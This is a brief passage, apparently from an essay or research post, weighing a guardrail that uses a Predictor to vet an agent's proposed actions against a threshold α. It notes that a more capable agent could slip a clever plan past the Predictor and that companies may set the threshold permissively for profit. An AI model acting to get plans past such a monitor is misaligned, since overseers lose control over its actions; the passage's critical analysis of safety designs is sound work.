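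The guardrail has better commercial prospects than the rest of the design because a company can add it to an agent it already sells. The guardrail would then have to assess actions proposed by an agent that may have learned more than it has, and a Predictor trained on a small fraction of the agent's budget could fail to identify the purpose of a clever plan. The company would also set the threshold α, and it would have a commercial reason to make it permissive, because customers pay for the tasks that the guardrail would block.
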